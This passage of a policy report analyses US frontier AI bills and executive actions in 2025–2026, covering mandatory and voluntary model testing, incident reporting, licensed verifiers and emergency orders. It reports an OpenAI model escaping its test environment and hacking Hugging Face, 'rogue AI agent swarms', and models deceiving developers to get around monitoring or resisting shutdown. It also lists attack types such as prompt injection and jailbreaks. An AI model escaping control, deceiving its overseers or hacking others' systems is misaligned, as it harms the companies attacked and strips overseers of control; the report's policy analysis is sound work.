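Chemical Facility Security News also objected that the bill would effectively create a license. It accepted that the department would get no direct regulatory power, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties made the program "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* went further and reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". That is a misreading, because the bill contains no such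 criteria. A stronger objection is that the bill does not define "participate" or set a deadline for finishing a test, so a department that required developers to wait for their reports could delay a release indefinitely. Romney's bill included an explicit power to prohibit, but it limited the initial review to 90 days.

The sponsors presented the bill as a way to gather information. The memo that Axios saw described a program to "collect data", and Hawley called it "common-sense testing and oversight". Some supporters, however, expect the bill to lead to much the same permanent regulation that critics fear, and they would welcome it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a precedent for imposing costs on AI development "when necessary"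 and as a possible start to international controls.

The program would also overlap with CAISI's testing, though only partly, because CAISI's evaluations are voluntary and mostly unclassified. S. 2938 does not mention the center or say how the two would share work, so a developer might have to answer to both. In September 2026, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

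Republicans' most common objection concerned China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would cost the country its edge over China. S. 2938 does not impose a moratorium, but it could slow a release. A group of senators took the other side in an August letter to the administration, although they were not writing about S. 2938. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, they thought clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentives to build and use trusted American models, and they wrote that evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

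Other critics thought the bill did too little. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has said that testing before release is important "but it is not enough", and he wants developers to report harmful events after release. Biometric Update, which quoted him, noted that S. 2938 has no standing system for this. The MIRI researcher's main complaint was that developers would not have to disclose anything before they started training or used a model internally. The bill does cover developers that have taken steps to begin a training run, so the secretary could presumably ask them for information, but they would have no duty to tell the secretary that they had begun.

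A bar on release cannot prevent an accident with a model that the company has not released, and this gap became more important in 2026. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released a coalition letter to the Senate that referred to "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The signers, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for independent evaluations before deployment "both internally and externally". ARI had welcomed S. 2938 a year earlier, when its president, Brad Carson, told FedScoop that the bill was "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability.

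### What has happened to the bill

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Cruz, who chairs the committee, had opposed similar bills in 2024. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action.

In early September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products posed existential risks. Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on a bill whose text had not changed since September 2025. Their letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems, and said, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump called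 the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on the national-security risks of attacks by AI agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, rather than in the committee that holds S. 2938. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Blumenthal urged support for the bill there, while Hawley focused on a newer proposal to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Graham (2026) reported the next day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced that proposal. It would punish companies and users after an agent hacks someone, so it would not need a testing program.

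Most of the Republicans at the hearing stayed closer to Trump. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar argument. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, thought senators increasingly understood that voluntary commitments were not enough. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluators to work inside companies during development and internal use, the stage at which S. 2938 is weakest.

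### Mandatory testing after S. 2938

The idea of compulsory testing gained ground in the second half of 2026, even though the bill did not. On September 9, OpenAI said it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Two days later, Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported on a draft that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block certain releases, with a role for the federal courts.

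The negotiators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft had one practical advantage over S. 2938 because Cruz could schedule a markup for it himself. He had already canceled one before the August recess. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is closer to Romney's list of dangers than to Hawley's. As of September 14, the negotiators had not published a text.

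Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Commerce, had called on the Senate floor for independent testing. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October she issued her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. By then she and the committee's chair were both working on other proposals, which made a separate committee markup of S. 2938 less likely.

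The newest bills go further than Hawley and Blumenthal's. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with a revised FRONTIER Act and finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would use the Energy Department.

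Hashim and colleagues also judged that Schiff's approval requirement would in effect write into law what the Trump administration was already doing. In the August letter, which Senator Schiff's office also published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators had already asked what public process and standards the administration used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict. Since then, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Any of these bills, including S. 2938, will lapse if Congress has not enacted it by January 3, 2027.

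## Why did voluntary testing by CAISI win unanimous committee support?

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would have the government test frontier models for some of the same dangers as S. 2938, but only when the developer agrees. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law but no power over any company, which largely explains the vote.

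The House Science Committee approved all ten AI bills it took up that day. By its own record, eight passed without dissent and the other two drew one vote against each. The bills on AI training at the National Science Foundation and on research into detecting AI-generated content passed without dissent, as the testing center bill did, though neither rests on a security argument. The unanimous vote for the testing center is therefore weak evidence that the security framing persuaded anyone.

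Representative Obernolte had introduced H.R. 9363 a week earlier. His cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Chairman Babin. The stated purpose of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is to ensure American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems. Obernolte's 2024 bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (Congress Docket, 2024), had almost the same purpose clause but included "safety", and the same committee approved it too. Dropping the word therefore does not explain the Science Committee's support, though it may matter more elsewhere.

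According to Cybersecurity Dive, the bill also leaves out preemption of state laws, which had set off a fight over the Great American AI Act, a much larger draft that Obernolte helped release earlier in June.

### What the center would do

At the markup, Obernolte replaced the introduced text with a substitute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and three months to appoint its director. The text is written as though no such center existed. It refers to the current one only in a line for the table of contents that still has the 2025 name, apparently by mistake.

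The center's first duty would be to evaluate and improve defenses against misuse of, and attacks on, important AI systems. The substitute lists seven threats without defining them. In their usual senses they are:

- Model serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when someone loads the file.
- Model tampering, or secretly changing a model's weights or behavior.
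- Data leakage, in which a system reveals private information, such as passages from its training data.
- Adversarial prompt injection, which plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.
- Model extraction, or copying a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.
- Jailbreaks.
- Supply chain attacks, which corrupt software, data or parts that a developer gets from someone else.

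The list does not include outright theft of model weights, but it is open-ended, and the center would also help write voluntary standards for data center security and security mechanisms built into hardware. It could improve companies' defenses only through advice, which the companies could decline.

For the second duty, testing, the director would set up a process for voluntary agreements under which the center evaluates a system for risks to "national security or economic security". The risks include cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the evaluations could be classified or unclassified. The substitute does not define "economic security", a loose term. The word "including" leaves room for risks beyond those listed, which Romney's bill did not. Under H.R. 9363, a director who thought a model's resistance to shutdown threatened national security could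 offer to test for it.

The center would also assess models from American companies and foreign adversaries, compare American and adversary progress against milestones it chooses, and look for flaws or "malign foreign activity" in AI systems. It would track companies' adoption of the voluntary standards and the barriers to it.

Unlike the bills that use 10^26 operations, H.R. 9363 has no compute threshold. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", based on the characteristics and capabilities that give a system implications for national or economic security. It would write the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that defends civilian networks. A capability-based definition will not go out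 of date the way a fixed compute threshold does, but developers could not know in advance which models it would cover. That uncertainty is much easier to accept in a voluntary program than in one with fines of $1 million a day.

### Who may take part, and what the center may not compel

An agreement would be open to any company or group with a "demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered system, including outside testing firms. The applicant must not be located in a foreign adversary, which the substitute defines by reference to a defense procurement law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A French or British developer would qualify. Because the rule restricts location, not ownership, the American office of a Chinese company might also qualify, unless the director turned it down.

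Developers would not have to sign testing agreements. The substitute gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so the center could not demand model weights, set a deadline, fine a company or delay a release. If a developer signed an agreement and the center found that its model gave an amateur real help with a nerve agent, the developer could fix the model, release it unchanged or withdraw from the program. The substitute allows the center to send its assessments directly to the National Security Council, but any government action would need authority from another law.

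The information companies share would also be exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could not publish it without their consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity" of the company related to that information. The drafters presumably wanted developers to be candid with the testers. But the limit on regulatory use is broad, and the substitute does not settle what happens if a company tells the center about a dangerous flaw and a state regulator later learns of the same flaw from a whistleblower. The company could argue that the regulator was using protected information.

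The director may publish the center's general assessments of American and foreign models but does not have to. That permission does not mention the evaluations done under voluntary agreements, so the public might never see those.

### Where agreement ended at the markup

The substitute authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, though the appropriations committees could give the center less. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal hiring and pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The program would end five years after enactment, so the bill would not make the center permanent.

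Members offered seven amendments to the substitute. The committee adopted three by voice vote, and the sponsors withdrew the other four. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records the same outcomes as the Republican majority's page.

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Foster (D-IL) | Develop standards for AI agents | Adopted |
| Valerie Foushee (D-NC) | Include research on explaining and interpreting models | Adopted |
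| George Whitesides (D-CA) | Assess trends in autonomous AI research and development | Adopted |
| Valerie Foushee (D-NC) | Add assessments of child safety | Withdrawn |
| Jay Obernolte (R-CA) | Raise the authorization to $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Jay Obernolte (R-CA) | Let the center hire as many experts as it needs | Withdrawn |
| Zoe Lofgren (D-CA) | Authorize appropriations and "reimbursement of loans" | Withdrawn |

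All three adopted amendments gave the center more to study or write standards for, and none put a duty on a company. Whitesides' amendment is the most interesting for AI safety because it covers AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, which Hawley and Blumenthal listed among the dangers in S. 2938. The committee added it to a security bill without a recorded vote. Members seem willing to have the government monitor such dangers as long as it does nothing more. Foushee's child safety amendment would have given the center a consumer protection task, but she withdrew it, and no reason appears in either party's record.

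Nobody at the markup defended the lower funding figure. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, then withdrew his amendment, saying the committee could not yet know the right amount. Babin went further in his opening statement, which the House Science Committee published. He said the funding should "perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments" and that he wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say whose opposition he feared, but both men were probably thinking of Republicans outside the committee, who would find a large new AI office harder to support than a small one.

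According to the Associated Press, $20 million a year would be about a quarter of the British center's budget, and $100 million would exceed it. The larger House draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, the same $100 million a year that Obernolte had just withdrawn. He may have been saving that figure for the larger bill.

Babin's statement also shows how a chairman could give his own party several separate reasons to vote for the bill. He tied it to the president's AI Action Plan, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and praised voluntary standards as something his committee knew well.

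### The bill on reporting AI flaws

The committee sent a companion measure to the House the same day, also by 29 to 0. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9333, with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to run a voluntary program for reporting and tracking AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. NIST would develop common definitions and a national database, so that if one company found a weakness in a model, others using it could be warned.

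In September 2024 the committee approved a forerunner, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have had NIST update its database of software vulnerabilities and support voluntary incident reports, according to Axios (2024). Obernolte, a cosponsor, promised to fight for floor time, but that bill also expired when the Congress ended. The newer bill still relies on companies to report incidents voluntarily, so a developer whose agent had broken into someone else's computers could choose not to disclose it.

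### What the executive branch did in 2026

The administration was already building a testing program without a statute while the committee was considering one. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

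The White House canceled the signing of an executive order due later that month. Trump said he was worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead over China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model before release, and the final version cut that to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

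Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Its section on frontier models gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to do two things, as the White House text sets out. They had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it. They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

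1. ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold;
2. give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who would get early access so that they could strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the partners get the model, so the public release could come even later. The order also bars reading this section as authorizing any mandatory license or preclearance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

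The order gave the leading roles to other agencies, and the Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, suggested that the new process might still build on CAISI's evaluations, since much of the government's technical expertise is there. On June 9, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing while the administration carried out the order. Its account is thin, but it fits the Associated Press's later report that the center had stopped releasing some findings.

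The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. Officials went over it with companies on August 4, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. The White House still had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

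Excluding open models is hard to reconcile with a concern about cyberattacks. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a company has published them.

### What a statute would add

Neither program can force a developer to take part, so H.R. 9363 would keep testing voluntary. The two programs differ considerably in other ways.

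| | White House framework | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models count | The NSA director | CAISI, with three other offices |
| The standard | A classified benchmark | A published definition |
| Risks named | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and economic |
| Open models | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Company's right to refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | Until a president ends it | Five years |

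Some of the bill's provisions need an act of Congress. The Freedom of Information Act exemption it relies on covers only information that a statute protects, and a president cannot bar states from using information as a basis for regulation or waive the pay laws for 15 experts. Developers would gain from the disclosure exemption and the limit on states, which may be why a bill about testing their models meets so little resistance. The center's funding does not need an authorizing law, because Congress already funds it year by year without one.

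A published definition would answer part of an objection that Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) made in October. The paper objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks. H.R. 9363 would do neither. It would leave the NSA's classified process running beside CAISI's public one, with no rule about which comes first, and a developer might face two definitions of the same kind of model.

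Supporters also hope that a statute would protect the center from the White House, but the bill offers less protection than they might expect. It would fix the center's home and duties in law and give the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy. But the director would have no fixed term, publication would be optional, and nothing would stop the administration from borrowing the center's senior staff. Most of what weakened CAISI in 2026 could happen again under H.R. 9363.

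### Progress since the markup

The committee vote is the last action listed on bill tracker Modern Action's page from early August 2026. No later vote by the full House has come to light, so the bill has not reached the Senate. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before the recess.

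H.R. 9363 could also advance through the defense act. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027 by mid-October. No sponsor appears to have announced that either version contains H.R. 9363, though negotiators could still add it. The bill is a plausible candidate because it costs little and one of its sponsors is the Science Committee's chairman, whose waiver the House rules would call for.

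If that fails, supporters will have to introduce it again in January, in a House with a Democratic majority and a new Science Committee chair. The case for it may also change. Two days after the November election, the industry group Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress for AI safety standards and hoped for more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

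## How does the FRONTIER Act regulate developers?

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on their models' dangers and to tell the government about serious incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors, and the commerce secretary could order a company to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, the bill would bar states from making the same kind of rules. Representative Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026. Its requirements would be mandatory, whereas H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee had approved four weeks earlier, would let any developer decline the government's tests.

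FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Obernolte's main partner on the bill was Representative Trahan, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. Under the bill, each company would examine its own models, outsiders would check the company, and a new office in the Commerce Department would read the results. S. 2938 would instead send models to a government laboratory before release.

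### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill grew out of a much larger text, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The draft covers subjects including frontier models, job training, AI fraud, free speech and liquid cooling for data centers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). It would also have written CAISI into law and had the center analyze the auditors' reports.

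Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced only the parts that concern commerce, which they had revised after comments from outside groups, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. CAISI does not appear anywhere in H.R. 9925. The other main changes were these:

| Subject | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier of developer | Over $50 million in revenue the year before | No revenue minimum |
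| Highest tier of developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Weapons named under catastrophic risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
| A model deceiving its developer | Not listed as an incident | Listed as an incident |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | An incident in itself | Not an incident in itself |
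| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws on developers | Displaced for three years | Displaced on three subjects, with no end date |

### Which models and companies it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, is meant for general use and can adapt to many tasks. A weather model, which S. 2938 would cover, would therefore fall outside this bill.

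The count includes any later training that a developer adds to an earlier model, presumably to stop companies from splitting one large run into several small ones. But the wording may also cover a small firm that does a little more training on someone else's open model that is already over the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. A company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates, must both pass the threshold. Developers in each tier have that tier's duties and all the duties of the tiers below it.

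| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

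Because a company must pass both thresholds, one that had raised and spent $3 billion but earned only $30 million would be in the lowest tier. A company must report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it makes the model available to third parties. A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could therefore train a very capable model and use it privately, with no obligations to the government until something went wrong.

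The new under secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, and must consider doing so at least every two years, but cannot lower them. Raising them keeps small companies outside the Act as costs grow. If later models need less computation and fall below 10^26, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as an incident

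The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

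A "critical safety incident" is what a developer has to report. The term covers any of these:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer or user loses control of the model;
- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

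The deception clause does not apply when a model deceives testers in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Without this exception, companies that tested thoroughly for deception would have more to report than those that didn't test for it. Unexpected deception in a coding test, for example, would still count if it was serious enough.

The bill neither qualifies "loss of control" in this way nor defines it, so a company would have to decide for itself whether an agent that ignored one instruction had escaped its control. S. 2938 does define the term, but far too loosely.

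Most of this language comes from SB 53, the frontier AI law that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 has nearly the same deception clause and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. H.R. 9925 drops that condition, so an agent that escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone would be reportable under the federal bill but might not be under California's.

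### Frameworks, reports and the new under secretary

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a frontier AI framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan would have to explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, protects model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would have to follow the plan and, if it made a significant change, publish its reasons within 30 days.

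H.R. 9925 would legally require a company to follow its own safety policy, which today is only a promise. An outside auditor would check the company's compliance once a year, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The company would have to publish the audit report but could redact trade secrets and security details.

Developers in every tier would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If lives are in immediate danger, they would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers would have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

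The reports would go to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum contents of a framework, the licensing of verifiers, and what counts as a significant change to a model or a framework. Federal rulemaking usually takes longer, even in an established office, and the bill authorizes no money for the new office. The office's only dedicated income would be a fee that covers the cost of registering large developers.

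Breaking the reporting rules would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. S. 2938 sets $1 million as its minimum fine. A large developer operating without registration would be fined $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI, though the attorney general could also seek an injunction. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law.

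### Licensed verifiers

The yearly audit determines whether a company did what it promised. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether those promises were good enough, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The June draft assigned both the audit and the assessment to the same licensed body.

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the report first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any faults, and the IVO another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill does not itself require the company to make the recommended fixes,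 but the under secretary's rules could specify when corrective action is mandatory.

The IVO tests whether a model has "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This cost-benefit test could be quite permissive. If a company expects its model to produce $100 billion of benefits, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, so on a plain calculation the model passes. The bill does not specify how to weigh lives against money, or whether the company's own profits count as benefits. The minimum requirements for assessments might settle some of this.

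The verifiers also have mixed incentives. The company chooses and presumably pays its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. But the under secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice. The bill also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by their willful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few auditors would take the work without some protection, but this immunity removes one of the usual penalties for a careless audit. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were really independent.

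### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. Romney's bill would have let an office prohibit a release after a review. H.R. 9925 would let a company release a model first and the government intervene afterward, though the secretary could also restrict models that the company never releases.

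An order would start as provisional, which requires only a preliminary determination. If both sides used all their allotted time, the process would go as follows.

1. On day 0 the secretary serves the order, and it takes effect at once. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. By day 10 the company must ask for a hearing, if it wants one.
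3. By day 40 the secretary must hold the hearing and rule. The burden of proof is on the secretary, but a hearing officer whom the secretary picks may conduct it.
4. On day 45 the provisional order lapses. To keep the restriction in force, the secretary must by then have issued a final order with written findings.
5. The final order lasts 90 days, to about day 135. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with fresh findings each time.

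Until there is a final order, a company could not go to court except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. After that, the federal district court in Washington would hear the case and could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models that a developer trains largely on its outputs. It could do little about a model whose weights were already public, since thousands of people might have copies.

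The same section would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other method. Requiring written findings, a hearing and a court's involvement would partly meet the senators' August request for a public process. An administration could still restrict a model for other reasons, such as to keep it from foreign buyers.

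### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A test case for the bill emerged the week it was introduced. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models for other developers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* described the hack as inadvertent and autonomous. In Rep. Lori Trahan's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, one sponsor, evidently referring to the same event, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

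The bill would have required only limited disclosure of the incident. A model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems has, on any ordinary reading, escaped its developer's control, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it. The reports are confidential, but state attorneys general who had signed up would see them. Starting in 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed and the figures combined. The secretary could have used an emergency order only if the hack threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

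The bill would not have done much to prevent it either. The framework must cover nine subjects, but they don't include keeping a model inside its test environment. The closest, cybersecurity, concerns protecting weights from theft or tampering. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on model containment and was pressing for a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The obvious place for it would be a tenth item in the framework, because the annual auditor would then check whether the company followed its own containment rules.

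On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, other members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) treated that bill as a direct reaction to the incident. The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written, because the FRONTIER Act bars any other law from authorizing such a shutdown unless that law expressly refers to the act's section on emergency orders.

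### How much of it is a security bill?

The FRONTIER Act makes little use of national-security arguments. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and it neither opens with a statement about foreign adversaries nor mentions China. The phrase "national security" appears only as a reason for keeping something confidential. For example, a developer may redact part of a report to protect national security, or delay publishing a report on a model that it has released confidentially for security reasons.

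The bill applies a standard of catastrophic risk throughout, which includes a model escaping control even if no foreign power benefits. It also uses the word "safety" freely, in the term "critical safety incident" and in the qualifications for auditors, a year after the administration removed the word from CAISI's name. The bill's clearest concession to security language is the title of the new under secretary.

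The sponsors' statements mix the arguments more, giving security as one reason among several and never as the main one. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte put protection from catastrophic risk first, followed by clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI. In his release, Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, credited the framework with promoting innovation and strengthening national security. The sponsor who mentioned the escaped AI system ended by saying that innovation and guardrails were both needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

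Jurisdiction may be part of the reason. A bill that regulates companies and overrides state law falls under the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Trahan sits, and its supporters need a case based on interstate commerce. Calling the bill a defense measure would not have avoided that committee, because the bill would still have needed its waiver.

### The bargain over state laws

Congress had already tried twice to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Cruz reworked it in the Senate so that states that did not comply would risk losing federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, and governors of both parties and child-safety groups had campaigned against it.

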